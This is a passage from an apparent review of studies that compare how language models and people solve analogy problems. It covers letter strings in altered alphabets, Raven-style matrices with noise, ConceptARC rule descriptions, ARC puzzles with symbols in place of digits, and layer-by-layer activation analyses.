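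*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) varied the alphabet more systematically, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% correct across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols.

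The difference was smaller on harder problems, in which the new string also had complications such as a reversed order or extra letters mixed in. People averaged 26% to 36% on these, depending on the number of complications, and with one complication they also did much worse with symbols. The evidence that people are steadier than models comes mostly from problems that people find easy.

### Whether a new alphabet requires counting

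Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet also requires counting, because the solver has to keep track of positions in an unfamiliar list. Language models of the time counted badly. To test this explanation, the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code.

On the problem above, GPT-4 wrote a program that looked up the position of each letter. Counting from zero, the letters of q a h v are at positions 12, 13, 14 and 15, and those of q a h m are at 12, 13, 14 and 17. GPT-4 inferred that the last letter moves two places. Since f is at 6, GPT-4 gave t, which is at 8.

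With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 one-step problems and 30 of 60 two-step problems, about the same as the people in the study. Without code, it did much worse than people. Its scores with code were nearly identical on a newly shuffled alphabet, so it wasn't relying on having seen the published problems.

Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the problems require counting. A solver doesn't need to know that f is the seventh letter, only which letters come after it. They add that the designers of letter-string problems meant to exclude arithmetic, because they wanted to study analogy in general.

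For one-step problems, Lewis and Mitchell have the better case. GPT-4 could name the next letter in every altered alphabet without a mistake, yet it still did much worse than people on the analogies. For two-step problems, trouble with counting is a more plausible explanation. But even with code, GPT-4 got nine of ten problems wrong when it had to extend a sequence by a two-step jump. In those cases it hadn't used code to measure the jump and had assumed it was one step. Webb and colleagues consider this further evidence of trouble with counting, but the size of the jump is also part of the relation, so a model that gets it wrong has failed to infer the relation, even if poor counting is the reason.

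In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) tested the counting explanation more directly by giving people and models the same five analogies in the ordinary alphabet, in Greek letters and in a made-up sequence of symbols. The table shows the average percentage correct.

| Solver | Ordinary alphabet | Greek letters | Symbols |
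|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children aged 7 to 9 | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o did much better than the children with the ordinary alphabet and much worse with symbols. The researchers then asked the models which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Llama did badly on these questions with symbols, so it may have failed the analogies because it couldn't work out positions in the list. Claude answered them well in all three alphabets, but its score on the analogies still fell from 68% to 46%, so trouble with positions doesn't explain its failures.

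The models had to answer in at most ten tokens, so the results show how well they did without a chain of thought, which newer models usually write.

### Newer models on the shuffled alphabet

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five newer models on Hodel and West's alphabet, with 600 problems for each step size. The table gives the percentage solved.

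| Model | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

People scored 51.5% on the two-step problems in the study by Webb and colleagues. Four of the five models scored higher, and GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes. The second premise of the argument therefore no longer holds for the best models on these problems. It still holds for some other models, such as GLM-5.3, whose score fell by half when the step went from one letter to two.

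However, this shuffled alphabet has been online since 2023, so models may already have seen it. Long and colleagues used only this alphabet and don't say whether the models could run code. They also didn't test the ordinary alphabet, so the scores don't show how much the shuffling lowered each model's performance.

### Whether people are equally steady

The argument's first premise implies that people who understand a relation will still succeed after irrelevant changes. Adults and children did so when Stevenson and colleagues changed the alphabet, but other studies found changes that do affect people.

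In the study by Webb and colleagues, people did much worse with two-letter steps than with one-letter steps. Hodel and West's students did well on the same two-step problems. Practice may be one reason, since each student solved 18 problems, including some in the ordinary alphabet, and saw an extra example that introduced the shuffled alphabet. Webb's participants solved six problems online for three dollars.

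Lewis and Mitchell compared people and models on two other kinds of problem from the 2023 study. In the digit matrices, a text version of Raven's matrices, they either moved the gap from the last cell to a random one or replaced the digits with symbols. In the story problems, people and models chose which of two stories had the same chain of causes and effects as a third. The researchers varied which story came first, and they also reworded the correct one so that its sentences no longer matched those of the third story one by one. The table shows the percentage correct before and after each change.

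| Change | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap moved away from the last cell | 72 → 77 | 81 → 48 |
| Symbols instead of digits | 72 → 70 | 81 → 79 |
| Correct story listed second instead of first | 78 → 78 | 100 → 72 |
| Correct story reworded | 78 → 70 | 86 → 72 |

Rewording the story lowered people's scores as well as GPT-4's. The human scores come from 720 answers to each version, so their drop is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4's larger drop amounts to five more wrong answers out of 36. People had apparently relied in part on the matching sentences, which were irrelevant to the analogy. It is more reasonable to conclude that they used both the relation between the stories and the surface similarity than that they had not grasped the relation, as the argument above would imply. The three-year-olds in the sticker game are a clearer case, since they failed when the objects looked misleading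 but succeeded once they had learned the names Daddy, Mommy and Baby.

GPT-4 did almost as well on the matrices when symbols replaced the digits, so it didn't depend on familiar digits. But its score fell 33 points when the gap was moved from the last cell, even though it could say where the gap was. This may be because a language model continues a text from its end, which makes a gap in the last cell the easiest to fill. When a model passes one test of irrelevant change and fails another, there is no simple answer to whether it grasps the relation.

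A fairer test compares how much the same change affects people and models. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) does this with newly invented problems. In one, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and the solver must say what goes with "oval" (the answer is c c). The best models did as well as people in several versions, but they were more sensitive to the order of the lines and struggled when the researchers added an irrelevant line, such as one pairing "pillow" with A P. In another set of problems, where the symbols depended on facts such as an animal's number of legs, the best model matched people in every version.

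### Raven's matrices with longer rows and noise

I-RAVEN-X applies the same idea to Raven's matrices. Camposampiero and colleagues started from the text version of I-RAVEN, which is itself a repaired version of RAVEN. They lengthened the rows from three cells to ten and let each attribute take up to 1,000 values instead of ten, but kept the same kinds of rule.

Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, added two kinds of noise to imitate a solver with imperfect vision. The first is up to ten extra attributes with random values, like a background pattern that has nothing to do with the rule. The second makes the values uncertain by giving the model three neighbouring values, with a probability for each, instead of a single value.

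The table gives the percentage of matrices solved. Chance is 12.5% for a model that picks from the options. The last three columns show results on the matrices with long rows and 1,000 values, with noise added.

| Model | I-RAVEN | Long rows, 1,000 values | Ten irrelevant attributes | Uncertain values | Both kinds of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (21 prompts per matrix) | 93.2 | 76.6 | – | – | – |
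| Llama 3 70B (21 prompts) | 85.0 | 74.2 | – | – | – |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 86.6 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 75.6 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6 | 82.8 | 77.0 | 63.0 | 23.2 |

The reasoning models o3-mini and R1 lost little or no accuracy when the rows and the range of values grew, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 lost more than ten points. The gap was much larger for arithmetic rules, in which one value is, for example, the sum of others. On attributes that follow such rules, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 8.4% for GPT-4 and from 45.0% to 0.4% for Llama 3, compared with 74.4% to 60.8% for o3-mini and 74.8% to 65.8% for R1.

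This comparison probably favors the reasoning models, because they picked from a list of options, whereas GPT-4 and Llama 3 seem to have had to produce the missing values. If the options are balanced as in I-RAVEN, a random guess gets any one attribute right about half the time. Camposampiero and colleagues had good reason to list the options, because without them the reasoning models sometimes found valid relations outside the test's rules, such as patterns in the binary codes of the numbers.

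Lengthening a row also makes the task harder when the rule is arithmetic, because adding nine large numbers takes more work than adding two small ones. A model could therefore fail for the same kind of reason that GPT-4 failed to count letters. The ten random attributes are a better test of the first premise, since a solver that knows the rule can ignore them. With them included, o3-mini's score fell by 11 points and R1's by six.

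The scores of 17.0% and 23.2% with both kinds of noise are close to chance. A solver can recover the original matrix from the uncertain values by taking the most likely value each time, because in this test the true value always has a probability above one half. ARLC, a program built to solve such matrices, still scored 88.0%, compared with 98.6% on I-RAVEN. The matrices therefore contained the information needed for the answer, and the two models failed to use it.

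That is good evidence that o3-mini and R1 were fragile, but both models are now out of date. There are no human scores to compare them with, and a person would find it very tedious to work through rows of ten cells with more than a dozen numbers in each.

### Being right every time

The altered problems discussed so far contain only text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 simple questions, more than half of which include an image. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that have small changes, such as different names or a different layout.

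The researchers ran each question six times. Pass@4 needs only one success, but Kelly and colleagues asked how often a model would be right on all four attempts at all four questions in a family, or 16 times in a row. If a model answers question j correctly in c_j of its six runs, the score for the family is

family score = product over the four questions of C(c_j, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs out of n. A model that is right in all 24 runs scores 100%. With a single mistake, one of the four factors becomes 5/15, and the score drops to 33%.

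| Model | Right on a single try | Right 16 times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged only 85.8% on the stricter score. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models have the ability but don't use it consistently. A model that lacked the ability would tend to fail all four questions in a family, but when the top 12 models failed any question in a family, they usually failed only one. Gemini 4 Carbon's stricter score of 80.5% is only slightly above the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four questions were unrelated. These results are evidence against inferring that a model lacks the underlying ability because it fails on a variant.

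Different models tended to fail on the same variant of a question, so the failures weren't just random. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, and the other three accounted for few of the errors. Something in that question made it harder for the models, although the researchers had checked that all four followed the same logic.

An AI judge, Claude Fable 5.2, attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and a second judge gave nearly the same share. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in the picture (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). More reasoning helped little with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbol problems but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. In 8% of the wrong answers, the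 model had responded to the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Hodel and West suspected this kind of error in GPT-3.

None of the exam's questions tests structural analogies. Kelly and colleagues wrote some, but none passed their quality checks. Only four question families ask the solver to find a rule in examples and apply it. The exam is therefore better evidence of how reliably models read pictures than of how well they grasp relations. The researchers also chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so models make more errors on the exam than they would on everyday questions.

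People may not be more consistent than the models. Four people tried each original question, and on the questions that made it into the exam they were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the top models on a single try. This figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers dropped questions that fewer than three of the four had solved. If their errors were unrelated, someone who was right 90.8% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. People's real consistency could be much better, since they may make the same few mistakes each time, but nobody in the study answered the variants or repeated a question.

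Across all the researchers' original questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on maths and symbols (76%), while models did worst on vision.

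## Right answers reached by unintended rules

A model that fails one variant of a question and solves the others may have the ability but use it unreliably. A model can also answer correctly without the ability the question's author wanted to test. Psychologists distinguish performance, the score a solver gets, from competence, the general ability behind the test. In the cup problem, a solver that picks two blue shoes only because no other option shows a blue shoe performs better than its competence, while one that works out "one more" but miscounts the shoes in the options performs worse.

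The distinction between performance and competence comes from linguistics. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses examples from infants and animals to argue that researchers should apply it to machines. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they seem to know more than their handling of toys suggests. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak English, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught a chimpanzee sign language, and he still failed to master its grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the competence itself.

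### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

Beger and colleagues tried to separate correct answers from use of the intended rule on the ConceptARC grid puzzles. They gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all 480 test grids and asked for both the new grid and a description of the rule in words. The models got the grids as tables of digits or as images, with or without being able to write and run Python code, and had one attempt per grid. The human answers came from the original study by Moskvichev and colleagues, whose participants drew their answers in an editor and described their rules. The table shows the percentage of grids solved at medium reasoning effort.

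| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73 | – |

Without Python, o3's modality gap was 71.5 points. The models often got even the size of the grid wrong when it was given as an image, and Python helped o3 by letting it analyse the picture with image-processing software.

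Some of the differences in the text scores have little to do with reasoning. Claude's score rises from 60.2% to 72.5%, about the human score, if correct grids in the wrong format are counted, while o3's and Gemini's scores don't change. With Python, o3 scored higher than people on counting puzzles (80% to 61%) but much lower on puzzles about cleaning up a pattern (47% to 89%). The answer to a counting puzzle is often a single short row, but a clean-up puzzle requires reproducing the whole grid without a mistake.

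### Removing the top and bottom objects

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to remove the top object and the bottom object and leave the rest. One person wrote almost exactly that, and so did Claude. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit that stands for their colour, and remove the first two. Here is a simplified version in which all the shapes have the same size:

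| Position | Example 1 | Example 2 | New grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | blue (1) | green (3) | yellow (4) |
| Middle | yellow (4) | cyan (8) | blue (1) |
| Bottom | red (2) | grey (5) | red (2) |

The intended rule and Gemini's rule both leave yellow in the first example and cyan in the second, because the middle shape happens to have the highest digit in both examples. But in the new grid, the intended rule leaves blue and Gemini's leaves yellow. Gemini's grid was wrong on the real puzzle.

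The digits are only labels for the colours. If blue had been 4 and yellow 1, the picture would look the same, but Gemini's rule would no longer fit the first example. A person looking at the colours could hardly come up with this rule, since yellow isn't greater than blue.

On the same puzzle, o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which didn't fit all of the examples. Beger and colleagues therefore had three categories:

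- An intended rule captures the abstraction that the puzzle's designers had in mind (the person's rule and Claude's).
- An unintended rule fits the examples but rests on something else (Gemini's).
- An incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples (o3's).

An unintended rule can also give the right grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude reached the correct answer by taking the colours that appear least often, sorting their digit codes and choosing the second smallest. Both rules give 4 for a row coded 1 4 7, but for 4 1 7 the intended rule gives 1 and Claude's still gives 4.

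One researcher classified each rule and another reviewed it, and the team discussed any disagreements. To check how reliable this was, four annotators independently classified 192 rules. On average, two annotators agreed on 84.8% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply that the annotators would agree about 49% of the time by chance, and that their actual agreement was 70% of the way from that level to perfect agreement. That is good for this kind of judgement, but annotator disagreement could account for a difference of a few points between two solvers.

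### How often a right answer had the intended rule

The next table shows the percentage of each solver's correct grids that came with each type of rule. The models received text input and could use Python.

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
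| People, from images | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The share was between 28% and 33% in o3's other text settings, so neither more reasoning nor Python made much difference. People and o3 gave incorrect rules about equally often, so nearly all of the gap comes from unintended rules.

The human figure of 7% is uncertain because 19% of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding these raises the figure to 9%. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the size of the gap between humans and o3 still depends on these unclassified rules.

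If a correct grid counts only when the rule behind it was an intended one, o3 solves 55% of the puzzles instead of 76%. People solve 54% if all their unclassified rules are counted as unintended, and about 66% if those rules were intended as often as the classified ones. So o3 may have been slightly ahead of people on correct grids but well behind them when the rule also had to be an intended one.

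People and models also worded their rules differently. People more often used words for objects, such as "shape", "line" and "square", while the models wrote more about cells, rows, values and neighbours. Beger and colleagues call this analysis preliminary because they chose the words themselves.

### Common kinds of unintended rule

One recurring shortcut was sorting by the digits that represent colours. Another was checking neighbouring cells instead of applying a spatial idea. For example, to find what lay inside a shape, Gemini checked whether a cell touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid.

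Some shortcuts relied on a feature that happened to coincide with the right answer. In a puzzle about which of several overlapping shapes is at the bottom of the pile, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding rectangle. This often works because a covered shape has cells missing, but it would fail if the bottom shape were nearly complete. On puzzles about overlapping shapes, 71% of the models' text rules that fitted the examples were unintended, the largest share for any concept. The average across concepts was 30%.

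Other rules were long procedures unrelated to the intended idea, or handled each example as a separate case. In a few puzzles, hardly any outputs were plausible, so a model could be right by luck. In one, the answer was a cyan line either along the top or down the right side, and o3 chose based on whether the grid already contained a cyan cell. A rule like that gives the right answer about half the time.

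These rules fit the examples by accident, so they can fail on the new grid. When o3 received the puzzles as text and could use Python, it drew the correct grid for 96% of the puzzles on which it stated an intended rule, but for only 55% of those on which it stated an unintended one. Gemini's figures were 95% and 54%. About half of o3's wrong grids came with an unintended rule.

### Images and the opposite error

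When given images, the models stated an intended rule more often than they drew the right grid. The table compares the percentage of grids the models solved with the percentage for which they stated an intended rule, whether or not the grid was right. All the models could use Python. The figures for text rules are calculated from the shares that Beger and colleagues published.

| Model | Text: solved | Text: intended rule | Images: solved | Images: intended rule |
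|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

o3 solved 46 percentage points fewer grids when the puzzles were shown as images instead of text, but it found the intended rule only 17 points less often. Grid accuracy alone therefore greatly exaggerates how much worse o3 was at finding rules in images. When o3 found the intended rule from images, it also produced a correct grid only about half the time, and Gemini did so about a fifth of the time.

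The researchers found visual errors, such as a wrong grid size or a slightly misplaced object, in 49% of o3's image answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. In many of their failures on images, the models had therefore found the rule but misread the grid or reproduced it wrongly. But o3 still missed the intended rule on 60% of the puzzles, and Claude on 86%, so misperceiving details was not their only problem.

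Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overestimate competence with text and underestimate it with images. The image claim holds for all three models. The text claim holds for o3 and Gemini but is doubtful for Claude, which stated an intended rule slightly more often than it solved the grid. Some of Claude's correct answers rested on unintended rules, but about as often it stated an intended rule and failed to apply it correctly.

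### Whether the comparison with people is fair

The models were given digits, but people saw only pictures. Someone who had to solve these puzzles from tables of numbers might also notice that the highest number is always kept. Firestone argues for "species-fair" comparisons, which allow for the different constraints on each kind of solver, and this comparison is not fair in that sense.

Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested people on the digits. They reply that they are disputing others' use of high scores on these same digits as evidence of humanlike abstraction. Their reply weakens that inference, but it doesn't show that models are more prone to shortcuts than people would be under the same conditions.

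With image input, the models saw pictures, as people did. Of the 140 grids that o3 solved from images with Python, 30% came with an unintended or incorrect rule, about the same share as from text. So the digits in the text input can't fully explain these rules. This evidence has limits too, because o3 could use Python to turn the picture back into numbers, and a misread picture can lead to a rule that looks like a shortcut.

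Moskvichev and colleagues recorded people's rules only when their grids were correct, so it is unknown how many people found the intended rule but made a mistake drawing the grid, or how many wrong grids came from shortcuts. This doesn't affect the comparison of 27% with 7%, which covers only correct answers. But people's total for intended rules could be higher than the 54% to 68% calculated from their correct grids alone.

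### Whether the stated rule is the rule the model used

A model could solve a puzzle in one way and describe another. To check for this, the researchers compared each stated rule with the grid the model drew, and the two matched in 92% to 98% of the classifiable answers. They counted some answers as matching despite small visual slips. They must have done this for the image results, because many correct rules there came with wrong grids.

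A match between a model's stated rule and its grid is good evidence that the model used that rule when the grid is wrong in the way the rule predicts, since the intended rule would have produced a different grid. The match is weaker evidence when the grid is right, because different rules can produce the same correct grid. Claude's rule and the intended rule, for example, both give 4 for the row 1 4 7. Some models that state an unintended rule for a correct grid may therefore have used a better method than they describe, and some that state the intended rule may have used a worse one. People can also find an answer and then struggle to explain it.

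The models' rules also changed from run to run. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 grids, and a model's rule fell into the same category all three times for only 54% to 56% of the grids. Some of this variation may come from the annotators, but an unintended rule in one run doesn't mean the model can't find the intended one. Across its four text settings, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the grids.

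### Who decides which rule is intended

Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology, objects that the puzzles expect the solver to figure out the author's intent. He eventually worked out the rules but didn't find them obvious. Any small set of examples fits many rules, and which one counts as intended is partly a matter of the designer's taste.

Beger and colleagues agree that unintended rules aren't wrong, but people usually find the intended ones. The researchers had about five classifiable human rules per grid, and for 476 of the 480 grids, at least one person who solved the grid stated the intended rule. Most people seem to share the designers' preferences, at least among those who took part.

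The objection is also stronger against some classifications than others. A rule that depends on which digit stands for blue is clearly worse than the intended rule, because its answer changes when the labels change, even if the picture stays the same. A rule that checks for a path to the edge of the grid is harder to judge. Being inside a closed shape partly means having no path out, and a mathematician might prefer that definition. The classification treats both rules as unintended, so the 27% probably mixes real shortcuts with some rules that are only unusual.

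### Digits and symbols on ARC-AGI

If models rely on the digits, their scores should drop when other symbols replace the digits. Beger and colleagues did an early test of this on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each digit with a symbol such as ! or ? and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2 at medium effort, running each version twice. The table gives the percentage solved.

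| Puzzles | Digits, first run | Digits, second run | Symbols, first run | Symbols, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2 | 80.8 | 63.2 | 67.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5 | 23.5 | 16.8 | 13.5 |

Scores dropped by an average of 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 points on ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5.2 lost about a third of its score. The researchers conclude that models like GPT-5.2 have overfitted to the digits through training on ARC puzzles, so their usual scores overestimate their general ability.

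Independent evidence also suggests that models have learned the ARC format in training. *ARC Prize 2025* quotes reasoning by Gemini 3 Deep Think that refers to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the correct ARC colours for those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Chollet and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the model was trained on a lot of ARC data, but they can't say how much that helped it.

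The drop with symbols has other possible causes. A model may split a row of punctuation marks into tokens differently from a row of digits, making the grid harder to read. Public puzzles may also be in the training data, in which case the symbols would disguise puzzles the model partly remembered. Shuffling the digits, so that 3 stands for blue and 1 for green, would keep the input equally readable and better test whether models depend on the usual color code. Even with symbols, GPT-5.2 solved about 65% of ARC-AGI-1, so most of its success didn't depend on the digits.

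### Newer models

All three models in the ConceptARC study have since been superseded. Two studies from late 2026 tested newer models, but neither had people classify the models' rules as intended or unintended.

Researchers from the same group made *PotARCin*, which checks whether a model can use one ARC rule in five ways. In the puzzle with the falling cells, the model would have to:

- write a program that makes the cells fall
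- judge whether each of five before-and-after pairs follows the rule
- invent a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work out a possible starting grid from a finished one

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 in the ordinary way, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 solved 63% and 73%. The models passed all five tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Gemini and Claude had similar ordinary scores, but Gemini passed all five tasks on 58% of the puzzles and Claude on 38%.

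Much of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passed each task 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. To measure what task variety adds, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. Doing five different tasks once revealed a failure 25.5% of the time, and doing one task five times revealed a failure 20.2% of the time. So most of the failures in this comparison would also have appeared with repetition of a single task.

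The researchers also report that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. Each task also ran in a new context, so the model had to find the rule again without seeing its program. The result does show that a model that formulates a rule in one run may not use it in the next, which fits the changing rules in the ConceptARC study.

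On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tasks only 1% to 8% of the time, and their programs were correct for 6% to 25% of the puzzles. There are no human scores for the five tasks, and many people who understand a rule couldn't write a program for it.

The other study, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), uses more new grids per puzzle, which makes it harder for an unintended rule to succeed by luck. It generated 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts, each puzzle with ten test grids, and gave them as text to eight open models. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%.

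A model that gets some of a puzzle's ten grids right and others wrong may be using an unintended rule that works only on some grids. It may also have found the right rule and made careless mistakes. A solver who knew every rule but got one grid in 20 wrong through carelessness would get all ten grids right on only about 60% of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues didn't ask for the rules, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

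The researchers found that more examples can help a solver settle on the right rule. A small network called VARC, which they trained from scratch on three examples of each puzzle, solved all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples of each, it solved all ten for 58%, more than any of the language models, which had only three. The researchers had suspected that three examples led the network to partial rules or shortcuts. The improvement supports this, although eight times as much training data would probably also have helped a network that wasn't using shortcuts.

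## How models represent relations internally

Two solvers can reach the same answer in different ways, one by matching objects and the other by matching the relation. Asking a model for its rule helps show which method it used, but a model can describe one method and use another. Open models offer another kind of evidence, since anyone can run them from their published weights and record or change their internal vectors.

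### The same objects or the same relation

Minegishi and colleagues adapted a task that psychologists use with children and apes. The model sees two sample pictures, each labelled with a made-up name such as "XXX", and has to say which of two new pictures is also a XXX. For example:

| Picture | Objects from left to right |
|---|---|
| Sample 1 | small blue circle, large blue circle, small blue circle |
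| Sample 2 | small red triangle, large red triangle, small red triangle |
| Relational match | small green square, large green square, small green square |
| Object match | small blue circle, small red triangle, large red triangle |

The relational match repeats the small-large-small pattern with new objects. The object match uses only objects from the samples but breaks the pattern. The name could refer to either one, so the researchers treated a model's choice as a preference rather than a right or wrong answer.

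The 729 problems combine five possible patterns of colour with the same five patterns of size. Each problem was run twice, with the options swapped the second time, so a model that always answers "Image A" scores 50%. The table shows how often models chose the relational match when they answered directly and when they reasoned in writing first. It lists the open models (Gemma, Qwen and InternVL) from smallest to largest within each family.

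| Model | Direct answer (%) | With written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2 | 83.4 |
| Gemma-4 E2B | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 74.3 | 97.9 |
| Gemma-4 26B | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.3 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 89.3 | 85.3 |
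| InternVL3 1B | 50.1 | 48.5 |
| InternVL3 8B | 28.9 | 51.7 |
| InternVL3 14B | 54.1 | 90.6 |
| InternVL3 38B | 100.0 | 98.8 |

Larger models generally chose the relation more often. InternVL3's apparent decline from 1B to 8B was a shift from choosing at chance to fairly consistently choosing the objects. Written reasoning helped most of the models that had favoured the objects, but it did not help Qwen3.5.

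Minegishi and colleagues compare the effect of network size to the relational shift in children. The two are similar, but network size is not equivalent to age, and the study did not test people.

Models could have solved these problems by choosing the picture with only one shape, because both samples and the relational match each used a single shape, while the object match mixed two. When the researchers gave the object match a single shape too, the scores of six models changed by at most two points. The check mattered for these six because they had all scored at least 89% before.

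### More objects, noise and a harder relation

Most models that had favoured the objects chose the relation more often when each picture contained more objects. InternVL3 14B chose the relation about 10% of the time with two objects and 83% with twenty. GPT-5.4-mini was at chance with two objects, fell to 23% with three and reached 67% with twenty. The researchers suggest that a longer row makes the pattern more noticeable and each object less so.

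Small random changes to the colours and sizes had the opposite effect, even though red objects stayed roughly red and small ones stayed small. Under the strongest noise, Gemma-4 26B fell only from 100% to 92%, but the smaller E4B fell from about 75% to 50%. A solver that first classified each object as red or blue and as small or large would have been less affected, at least until the noise made the colours ambiguous.

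The three strongest commercial models had perfect scores, so the researchers made a harder version in which the samples share only the number of objects. If the samples are three red squares and three blue triangles, the relational match is three green circles and the object match is five red squares. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relational match 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93% and GPT-5.4 82.5%. Gemma-4 26B chose it only 57% of the time, though it had scored 99.7% on the patterns. A model's preference for one kind of relation therefore doesn't reliably carry over to another.

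### Comparing activations layer by layer

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector, called an activation, for every token. Minegishi and colleagues recorded the activation for the last token of each of the four pictures at every layer, then measured how similar the four activations were.

They compared the similarities with two templates. In the relational template, the relational match is similar to both samples and no other pair is similar. In the object template, the object match is similar to both samples instead. A layer's score on each template is the correlation between the template and the measured similarities. Here is an example with invented similarities:

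| Pair of pictures | Similarity | Relational template | Object template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 and sample 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sample 1 and relational match | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Sample 2 and relational match | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Sample 1 and object match | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Sample 2 and object match | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Relational match and object match | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

This layer would score 0.96 on the relational template and −0.48 on the object template, so it groups the pictures by relation.

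In Qwen3.5 0.8B, which was at chance on the task, the object template fitted better than the relational template at every layer. In the 4B and 9B models, the object template fitted better in the early layers, so these models also grouped the pictures by their objects at first. The relational template fitted better from about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% of the way through the 9B model.

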